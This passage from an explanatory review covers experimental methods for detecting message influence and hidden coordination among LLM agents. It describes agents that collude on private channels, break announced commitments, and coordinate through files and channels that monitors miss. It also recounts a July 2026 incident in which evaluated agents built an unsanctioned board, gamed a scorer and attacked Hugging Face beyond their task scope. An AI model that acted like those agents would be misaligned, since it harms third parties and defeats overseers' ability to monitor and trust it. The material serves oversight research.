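The first term on the right is drift, the change in the agent's preference between rounds. The second is the uncertainty within each of the two rounds. An agent that chooses A with probability 0.5 in both rounds is expected to switch 50% of the time, entirely because of uncertainty. An agent whose probability of choosing A falls from 0.95 to 0.05 is expected to switch 90.5% of the time, and drift accounts for 81 of those percentage points.

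For Qwen, the partner's message reduced drift by 4.22 points and uncertainty by 8.72. Unrelated text without a partner label reduced drift by only 0.95 points but uncertainty by 6.44. It seems that almost any text made Qwen more decided within a round, and that a relevant message from the partner also helped keep its preference steady between rounds.

For Gemma and Granite, the partner's message also reduced uncertainty, but it increased drift by slightly more, so their totals were near zero.

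### The same message after different behavior

In a second replay experiment, the researchers set the partner's last action to A or B and inserted one of two standard sentences as its message. The partner said either that it intended to pursue the mutually beneficial outcome or that it intended to put its own score first. The table shows the change in expected switching, in points, when the selfish sentence replaced the cooperative one.

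| | After the partner chose A | After the partner chose B |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | +3.2 | −3.6 |
| Falcon | +39.8 | −0.8 |
| Gemma | +11.9 | −24.3 |
| Granite | +19.9 | −12.7 |

After a partner had chosen A, a selfish message made every model's play less steady. After a partner had chosen B, the cooperative message made play less steady than the selfish one did, and the difference was clear for Gemma and Granite. One plausible reading is that agents become less steady when a partner's message doesn't match its earlier choices, though the researchers don't claim this, partly because A and B mean different things in the four games.

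Half the difference between the two columns measures the dependence on history, which is 3.4 points for Qwen and 16 to 20 for the others. Averaging the columns instead would make Granite look almost unaffected by the messages, at +3.6. Messages clearly affected Granite and Gemma here, even though deleting their partners' real messages had changed little. Perhaps the real messages were so alike that the agent learned nothing new from any single one.

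### Removing a direction inside the model

The third experiment, which used Qwen and Falcon in the Prisoner's Dilemma, changed the models' internal states instead of their prompts. At every second layer, the researchers recorded the hidden state just before the model chose an action, once after the cooperative sentence and once after the selfish one. They averaged the hidden states for each sentence over the partner's two possible actions. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction d in the space of hidden states.

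They then let the agents play new games with messages. Each time an agent chose an action, the program removed the part of its hidden state h that lay along this direction:

h′ = h − (h · d)d

The program did not intervene while the models wrote messages. In both models, removing the direction at layers 20, 22 or 24 out of 28 significantly increased switching, but removing it at layer 18 or earlier did not. The largest effect in Qwen came at layer 22, where switching rose from 6.0% to 70.0%. Qwen went back to alternating confidently, much as it played without messages. Its choices in each round were about as certain as a 97-to-3 preference, so it was not choosing at random.

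The result shows that steady play depended on this part of the hidden state, but it does not show that the direction specifically carries the effect of messages. The researchers compared adding the direction with adding a random one of the same size, but they never removed a random direction. Removing something else at layer 22 might also have disrupted play. Even removing a random direction would be a lenient control, because a hidden state has thousands of dimensions and a random direction usually accounts for very little of it. A stricter test would remove an unrelated direction that accounts for as much of the hidden state as the original direction does.

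The two sentences also favor different actions, so the direction may partly represent a preference for A over B. Removing that preference from a late layer would disturb the choice whether or not messages had shaped it. Removing the direction in games without messages would help distinguish this preference from the effect of messages, because a direction that only carries the effect of messages should matter little there. *Social Circuits behind Multi-agent Echo Chambers* uses a complementary method that replaces selected activations in the receiver and checks whether the replacements reproduce a message's effect.

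### Fixed histories and continued play

The two replay experiments hold the history fixed, so they measure only a message's immediate effect. The whole-game comparison and the removal experiment let play continue, so they also measure what happens when a changed action alters the partner's next move.

*Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) combines features of both in a social-deduction game, where players with hidden roles talk and vote. The researchers saved 30 games at the start of each day. From each saved point, they rewrote one player's language for a whole day and generated new play from that player's first rewritten speech onward. The original and rewritten versions were identical up to that speech.

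The researchers also continued each game twice without rewriting anything, to measure how much the model's answers varied on their own. They needed this check because the answers varied even at temperature 0, the setting meant to minimize randomness.

### Changing the partner instead of the message

Researchers can also estimate influence over a long conversation by replacing the whole partner. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs drawn from seven models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. Each model debated a copy of itself and several other models. The researchers converted the replies into vectors that capture similarities in wording and meaning, and compared where the debates ended.

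Let s_A be model A's final reply after debating a copy of itself, s_B the same for model B, and m model A's final reply after debating B. The partner's pull on A is:

pull = (m − s_A) · (s_B − s_A) / ‖s_B − s_A‖²

A pull of 0 means that A moved no closer to B's usual ending, and a pull of 1 means that it moved the full distance. On average, Claude Haiku 4.5 moved the least (0.266) and GPT-4.1 nano moved the most (0.665). A model counts as dominant over another if it pulls the other more than the other pulls it. Claude Haiku dominated all its partners, most strongly Nemotron, by 0.538. It also commented on the conversation itself more than other models did, and its partners started doing so too.

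These figures probably overstate influence, because the pull is positive on average even when the partner has no effect. A model's replies vary between runs, and s_A appears in both parts of the formula. If A ends its debate with itself in an unusual place, a second run will tend to look like movement toward B. For example, if each model's variance between runs equals the squared distance between the two models' typical endings, the pull will be about one third without any influence. Running each model against itself twice and calculating the pull between those runs would give the right baseline. Random variation alone can also make a more variable model look easier to influence.

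Even with that baseline, swapping the partner changes the content, style and length of every message at once, so it can show that the partner matters but not which feature of its messages caused the effect. The study measured how models wrote and what positions they took, so its results may not carry over to actions in a game.

### Larger models

In *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026) used larger models in a four-player Stag Hunt. Each player broadcast one word and then chose to hunt stag or hare. Players who chose stag scored 10 points if all four chose it and nothing otherwise, while those who chose hare always scored 3. The paper cites an earlier experiment in which one-word messages raised cooperation from 0% to 96.7%.

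Their own experiment limited which messages each agent could see. The prompt described these limits in only one of the two versions. The table shows how often all four agents chose stag over 20 games of five rounds each.

| Messages an agent can see | Prompt describes who sees what | Prompt does not |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | 70% | 100% |
| Two neighbors' | 5% | 100% |
| Only the central agent's (which sees all) | 0% | 80% |

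Hiding one of the three incoming messages made no difference if the prompt didn't mention the limit. Agents may still have used the messages they could see, because if all four broadcast "stag", the hidden message only repeats the other two. Describing the limit in the prompt, however, almost eliminated cooperation. The researchers suspect that the description made agents worry about the intentions of players whose messages they couldn't see.

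The prompt that didn't describe the limits also left out the number of players. In the top row, where agents saw every message under both prompts, cooperation still differed by 30 points. The wording of the instructions can therefore have a large effect on cooperation without any change in the messages.

When the researchers made one agent always broadcast "stag" but hunt hare, the other agents chose stag 98% of the time in the first round and 43% in the second. Mixtral and DeepSeek agents usually stopped choosing stag for good, while Qwen and Llama agents often kept choosing it and earning nothing. They may have still trusted the broadcasts or favored stag regardless of them.

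In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents do what they announce. They assigned announcements to nine models in six single-round games, and the models acted differently from their assigned announcement in 56.6% of cases. This rate needn't reflect deliberate deception. If every option is assigned equally often, an agent that ignores announcements and always takes the same action will deviate half the time in games with two options and five-sixths of the time in games with six.

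In a follow-up, *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick write their own announcements over ten rounds, in groups of five. In one game, diners split a bill equally and each does better by ordering the expensive meal, though all are better off if everyone orders the cheap one. One Llama agent among four Claude agents earned 0.02 points per round, while the Claude agents averaged 2.62. The researchers conclude that Llama, unlike Claude and GPT, treats announcements as commitments, so it orders the cheap meal when the others promise to.

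The paper's own results for groups of five Llama agents suggest another explanation. Those agents usually announced that they would order the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one. Since they did this even after hearing the others announce the expensive meal, they may order the cheap meal whatever the others announce. The experiment never removed or changed an announcement, so it can't show whether an agent trusts the announcements or orders out of habit. Rerunning a saved round with the other agents' announcements changed from "cheap" to "expensive" would test this.

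## Testing for hidden coordination

In the repeated games above, anyone could read an agent's message and see what it proposed. Hidden coordination is harder to detect because it is joint behavior that overseers would not infer from the plain meaning of the messages. The agents need not intend to hide anything. They might respond to regularities in each other's wording, use a channel nobody monitors, or act alike because they share the same training.

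### Removing, replacing and rewording a message

As in the earlier experiments, removing a message tests whether its presence has an effect, and replacing it with a mismatched one tests whether its content does. Testing for hidden coordination requires a third intervention, rewording the message while keeping its plain meaning. If the receiver then behaves differently, something besides the plain meaning affects its behavior.

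Suppose two agents exchange messages during an auction and both keep their bids low. If the bids rise when an experimenter removes the messages or replaces them with mismatched ones, but stay low when the messages are reworded without changing their meaning, the agents are coordinating through the messages' overt content. An overseer could have inferred this by reading them. If the bids also rise after rewording, they depend partly on the exact wording. If no intervention has any effect, the messages may be irrelevant, or the agents may be getting the same information another way.

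If rewording a message changes what the receiver does, the original wording may have carried information beyond its plain meaning, or the receiver may be sensitive to phrasing, as language models often are. To tell these apart, an experimenter has to vary something that only the sender knows and check whether the receiver's behavior changes with it.

In an invented example, a sender knows whether a client has accepted an offer but tells the receiver only that a report is finished. The receiver then chooses A or B. The table shows how often it chooses A in two cases.

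| | Original wording, client accepted | Original wording, client refused | Reworded, client accepted | Reworded, client refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The wording carries information | 70% | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| The receiver is sensitive to phrasing | 70% | 70% | 50% | 50% |

When the wording carries information, the receiver's choice depends on the client's answer, and rewording removes this dependence. If both answers are equally common, the mutual information between the answer and the choice falls from 0.12 bits to zero. When the receiver is only sensitive to phrasing, the mutual information is zero both before and after rewording.

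The overall share of A choices stays at 50% when the wording carries information and falls from 70% to 50% when it doesn't, so an experimenter who compared only that share would get the result backwards.

The person or model that rewords the message must not know the sender's private fact, or the new wording could convey it too. Someone also has to check that the rewording keeps the plain meaning, including how certain the sender sounds. Even a clear positive result does not show that the sender meant to pass anything on, because the sender may just write differently after good news. A negative result applies only to the features the rewording changed.

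### Numbers without an agreed meaning

Experimenters can't test latent channels or bare numbers by rewording the messages, because the messages have no plain meaning to preserve. *When Numbers Start Talking* studies bare numbers. Pairs of agents using the same model played versions of the four games described in the previous section. The researchers told each agent to act as either a cooperative or a selfish character, without telling it which character its partner had.

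In one condition, the researchers told each agent to send its partner a message of ten numbers but gave the numbers no meaning. In a second, they asked each agent for ten random numbers without mentioning communication. In a third, a computer program supplied random numbers in place of the agents' own. Other pairs exchanged messages in English or no messages at all. The experiment covered 26,880 games with four models.

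The instructed numbers were far from random. In single-round games with decimal numbers, the five most common numbers made up 65% to 100% of everything an agent sent, depending on the model and game. These numbers often came from the game's payoffs. For example, GPT-4o mostly sent 5 in Harmony, where 5 was the reward for mutual cooperation.

The researchers then tested whether receivers' choices were associated with the most frequent number in the messages they got. They ran a separate test for each combination of model, game, pair of characters and number format.

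| Source of the numbers | Significant tests, single round | Significant tests, ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Agents told to send a message | 21 of 60 | 29 of 69 |
| Agents asked for random numbers | 23 of 57 | 12 of 63 |
| Computer program | 0 of 53 | 3 of 61 |

Chance alone would produce about three significant results in each cell. The researchers conclude that receivers respond to numbers written by agents. They argue that in single-round games only the received message differs between runs, so nothing else could explain the association.

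However, the test as described pools the choices of both players, and in mixed pairs the two players have different characters. In Snowdrift, the most common exchange between a cooperative and a selfish GPT-4o agent began with the cooperative agent sending a row of 3s and the selfish agent answering with 5s. The cooperative agent then cooperated and the selfish one did not. In the pooled data, agents that received 5s cooperated and agents that received 3s didn't. This pattern could appear even if neither agent had read the other's message, because each agent's character could explain both what it sent and what it did.

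Computer-generated numbers don't depend on character, so they would show no such association. Mixed pairs contribute up to 32 tests per source, enough to account for every significant result in each cell of the table. The totals therefore don't establish that messages influenced the receivers' choices. Each agent also saw its own message before choosing, and the second agent wrote its message after reading the first agent's. An association between the second agent's message and the first agent's choice could arise because the first agent's message affected both.

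A message intervention would avoid both problems. Just before an agent chooses, the experimenter would replace its partner's numbers with numbers that an agent with the same character and position had sent in another run.

The paper also examines which models responded specifically to intentional signals. It correlates the changes in cooperation over ten rounds in each condition with the changes when the agents exchanged English messages. The table gives the average correlations for decimal numbers and for silence.

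| | Told to send a message | Asked for random numbers | Computer-generated numbers | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.31 | −0.22 | −0.25 | −0.39 |
| Mistral Large | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.18 | −0.06 |

The researchers report that intentional signals brought GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 closer to their behavior with English messages than other kinds of number did, and that no kind of number had a distinct effect on Mistral Large or Claude Haiku. The evidence for the first two models is weak. GPT-4o's correlation was about as high without messages, so the game itself probably produced most of it. DeepSeek-V3's correlation was 0.31, with a 95% interval from −0.62 to 1.24, so there may be no relationship.

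Comparing cooperation rates with those in silence gives a clearer result for GPT-4o. In single-round Stag Hunt games, its mixed pairs cooperated 52% of the time in silence and 35% with instructed decimal numbers, while random numbers made no visible difference. Mistral Large, however, reacted to meaningless numbers. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, its cooperative pairs cooperated 59% of the time with computer-generated numbers, compared with an average of 95% in the other conditions. An overseer who saw only the change in cooperation could mistake this presence effect for communication.

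The researchers recommend that monitors look for messages that are less random than true noise, since all four models produced them. This would detect structure, but structured messages don't imply coordination. An agent that always sent 5 would produce highly structured messages that carried no information. In Stag Hunt, one common exchange paired a row of 4s from the cooperative agent with a row of 3s from the selfish one. The cooperative agent then cooperated in nine runs and didn't in the other nine, so a monitor could not have predicted its choice from these numbers.

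### Plans that agents don't carry out

A readable message can also mislead overseers, because agents may write down a plan and then not follow it. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) presents an auditing system that measures what agents write separately from what they do. In its tests, several agents divide up a job, such as assigning software tickets or transferring hospital patients, by first discussing it and then choosing their actions. The system can also open a private channel between a group of these agents, called a coalition.

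To measure actions, the researchers calculate regret, the amount of joint reward that the coalition's choices cost the group:

regret = F(x\*) − F(x_S, x_rest)

F is the group's score, x\* is the solution the group would normally reach, x_S is what the coalition chose, and x_rest is a fixed set of choices for everyone else. If the group would normally score 10 and the coalition's choices lower this to 7, the regret is 3. A separate language model reads the conversations and judges how collusive they are.

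The two measures often give different results. Nakamura and colleagues describe "collusion on paper", in which agents use their messages to plan collusion but often choose actions that aren't collusive. They suggest that the agents may coordinate badly or have no suitable action available. The agents may also write about a plan because their prompt describes a secret goal, and then choose the same actions they would have chosen without the conversation.

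| | Actions serve the coalition | Actions do not |
|---|---|---|
| Messages contain a plan | Open agreement followed by action | Collusion on paper |
| Messages contain no plan | Possible hidden coordination | No sign of collusion |

A transcript shows what an agent wrote but not whether another agent acted on it, so a plan in the text is not evidence of coordinated action.

Regret has the opposite weakness. The formal definition counts any large enough loss of joint reward, so two agents making independent mistakes can meet it. The method makes it easy to calculate how the group would have scored if the coalition had acted differently, but that calculation measures the harm the coalition's actions did, not what caused those actions.

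The private channel comes closer to a causal test because the researchers add it deliberately. They report that most models they tested showed some collusion on such a channel without instructions to collude. But opening a channel changes several things at once. It gives agents more text to read, a reason to treat one partner differently, and a way to divide up work. Agents divide up work in the paper's own example of an unprompted exchange, where one claims a poster task and suggests avoiding duplicate effort. Replacing the private messages with ones from another job would show whether the content of the original messages led to the actions.

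### Group patterns in a game without messages

Other researchers look for coordination in agents' actions alone. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, applied a method that splits the information a group carries into parts. For two agents with actions X₁ and X₂ and some later outcome Y:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundancy + unique₁ + unique₂ + synergy

Redundancy is information about the outcome that each agent's action provides on its own, and unique information is what only one agent's action provides. Synergy is information that only the two actions together provide. Suppose two agents each toss a fair coin and the outcome Y is whether the coins match. Neither coin alone gives any information about Y, but the two together determine it, so synergy is one bit, and redundancy and both unique parts are zero.

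*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) summarizes the experiment. Groups of ten agents made guesses and learned only whether the group as a whole was too high or too low. They couldn't see one another's guesses and didn't know the group's size. Riedl randomly assigned groups to an ordinary prompt, one that gave agents personas, or one that asked them to think about the other agents.

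Groups with the ordinary prompt showed strong synergy over time but little alignment between agents. Synergy and redundancy predicted success in combination (interaction coefficient 0.24, p = 0.014), but neither did alone. The paper's interpretation is that groups need both shared direction and different roles.

Like mutual information, these measures need shuffled data as a baseline. Shuffling the guesses among agents within each round keeps the group's total but removes any lasting roles. Shifting each agent's record by a different number of rounds keeps its individual habits, but the agents' guesses no longer line up in time. If the real data score higher than both kinds of shuffled data, neither the group totals nor the agents' separate habits can fully explain the result.

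Shuffling can't show how the agents became aligned, however. All ten agents receive "too high" in the same round and may lower their guesses together. Shifting their records breaks this shared reaction too, so the real data would score higher than the shuffled data even if each agent responded only to the feedback. Since these agents exchanged no messages, their alignment must come from the feedback, their prompts and their common training. The random assignment does show that prompts can change how a group behaves, but it doesn't test whether agents influence each other through messages.

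### The message board in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages during a cybersecurity evaluation. Some then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The main independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI.

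They found that about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 agents took part in the attack. Many of the agents had received tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. These agents wanted to trick the automated scorer and hoped Hugging Face held clues about how it worked.

The messages were terse but mostly readable, and the agents used them openly to assign work, ask for help and share results. Anyone who read the board could have inferred that the agents were coordinating. The coordination was hidden because overseers weren't watching the channel, and rewording the messages would probably have made little difference.

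The evidence about the board's effects is observational. METR describes no test in which anyone removed or changed a message and reran an agent. The investigators could not query the model behind about 95% of the agents, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. The investigators studied about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and traced messages to the agents that wrote and read them.

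Some of this evidence is still strong. Toward the end of the period, agents began signing messages so that others could confirm who had sent them. Checking a signature requires a key that the sender has posted on the board. As in the tasks with divided information, the receiver could not have supplied this itself, so an agent that checked a signature correctly must have used the posted key.

In another exchange, an agent asked the board for consent before emailing the owner of a private dataset. A second agent objected that the email would be social engineering. The first agent noted the objection in its reasoning and seems to have heeded it. The objection probably influenced its decision, although the agent had raised the same worry before asking and might have decided against the email anyway.

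It is harder to tell how far the board caused agents to join the attack. Participation among agents on the board rose quickly from about 20% to over 90% after one of them confirmed an early success. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it". Analysis software labeled the motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, 25 as having an assignment or a role in a division of labor, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. An agent could have several motives, and the investigators didn't have time to check the labels in detail.

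These figures lack a comparison group. The evaluation launched tens of thousands of agents, but the investigators analyzed only those that had used the board. Agents that never found the board would be an imperfect comparison, because those that found it usually had impossible tasks and were already looking for ways to cheat. METR also had a language model read the transcripts and score how much each message seemed to change what its reader did, so these scores are informed judgments rather than measurements of influence.

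A researcher could test the effect directly by replaying saved runs in a sealed simulation. About 5% of the agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which the investigators could query. The researcher could stop one of these agents' runs just before the agent reads a post about the attack, then continue it with the real post, with no post, and with a post about another project. The results would apply to GPT-5.6 Sol but might not carry over to the model that did most of the work.

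It is also unclear whether the board helped the agents. METR believes that they reached some milestones they couldn't have reached alone, but says that judging this properly would take further experiments. The agents found answers early on that would have passed, but then spent days trying to get around a check that, as METR understands it, OpenAI wasn't running. They had taken the idea of the check from a published paper about the evaluation, so many of them could have made the same mistake independently.

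*Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) compares agents with shared and private memory, a comparison that the incident lacks. The agents could write to a shared store, but nobody told them it was shared or asked them to collaborate. In two versions of the software, they jointly succeeded in 49 and 47 of 50 test environments. When the researchers made each agent's store private and left the interface the same, the agents succeeded in none. They could still write notes for themselves, which suggests they failed because they lacked other agents' entries. Swapping entries between test environments would show how much the entries' particular content mattered.

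### Coordination with no message to remove

An experimenter who removes direct messages and sees no change in the agents' behavior may conclude that they aren't coordinating. This is a false negative if they coordinate by another route, such as shared files. One agent can edit a file that another reads later, and the message log won't record the exchange.

*When Agents Coordinate* (2026) measures how much teams of coding agents use direct messages and files to coordinate. In one task with eight agents, direct messages took up about 10,500 tokens per run when agents could choose how to coordinate. When the researchers required them to use files, this fell to 1,700, while the tokens spent on writing and reading files roughly doubled. In a second experiment, each agent worked from a file that the previous agent had produced, so removing direct messages would leave the team's main channel in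 place.

Developers have a reason to prefer files, because one agent can write a file once for many others to read. In the first experiment, the total tokens used for coordination grew with the number of agents raised to a power between 1.70 and 2.11, or between 1.12 and 1.32 when files were required. Doubling the team would therefore multiply those tokens by about 3.2 to 4.3 without the file requirement, and by 2.2 to 2.5 with it. Tests that cover only direct messages will miss more coordination as teams move to files. An experimenter can treat a file as a message and replace its contents just before another agent opens it, but first has to know which files agents read.

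Closing one channel may change nothing if the same information also travels by other routes, as with the duplicate messages discussed earlier. METR found that agents in the July incident had set up another board about five hours before the main one, and that some passed files through outside services.

As in the matching games described at the start, copies of one model can act alike without any channel between them. Suppose two agents each pick A with probability 0.9 on half of all problems and 0.1 on the other half. If they choose independently on each problem, they match on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of problems. An observer who knew only that each picks A half the time overall might expect 50%.

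An analyst can get the right baseline by pairing agents from separate runs of the same problem. These agents can't have communicated, but they will also match 82% of the time. Only a higher rate among agents that worked together would suggest that they exchanged information.

The July incident shows how such a likeness can look like an idea spreading. One agent created a personal mailbox on the board, and about five hours later another agent did the same. METR believes the second agent had not copied the first, and both were dealing with an overcrowded board. Other agents did copy the idea later, so the convention spread partly by copying and partly by reinvention.

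The board itself had a similar history. On July 6, OpenAI replaced the system that agents had used for an earlier board, and it says this erased all the messages there. Two days later, newly started agents were exchanging messages again, and the founder of the main board didn't know that another one already existed. This suggests that agents didn't need to read the old messages to start a new board, although the erasure was not a controlled experiment. OpenAI researchers told METR that the models involved had tended to improvise boards since at least May.

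An experimenter can test for the influence of shared training by replacing one agent with a different model and keeping the task and channels the same. If the joint behavior continues after every known channel is removed but disappears when the models differ, the models' similarity is a likely cause. The behavior may also disappear because the new model is worse at the task, so the experimenter should first check how it performs alone.
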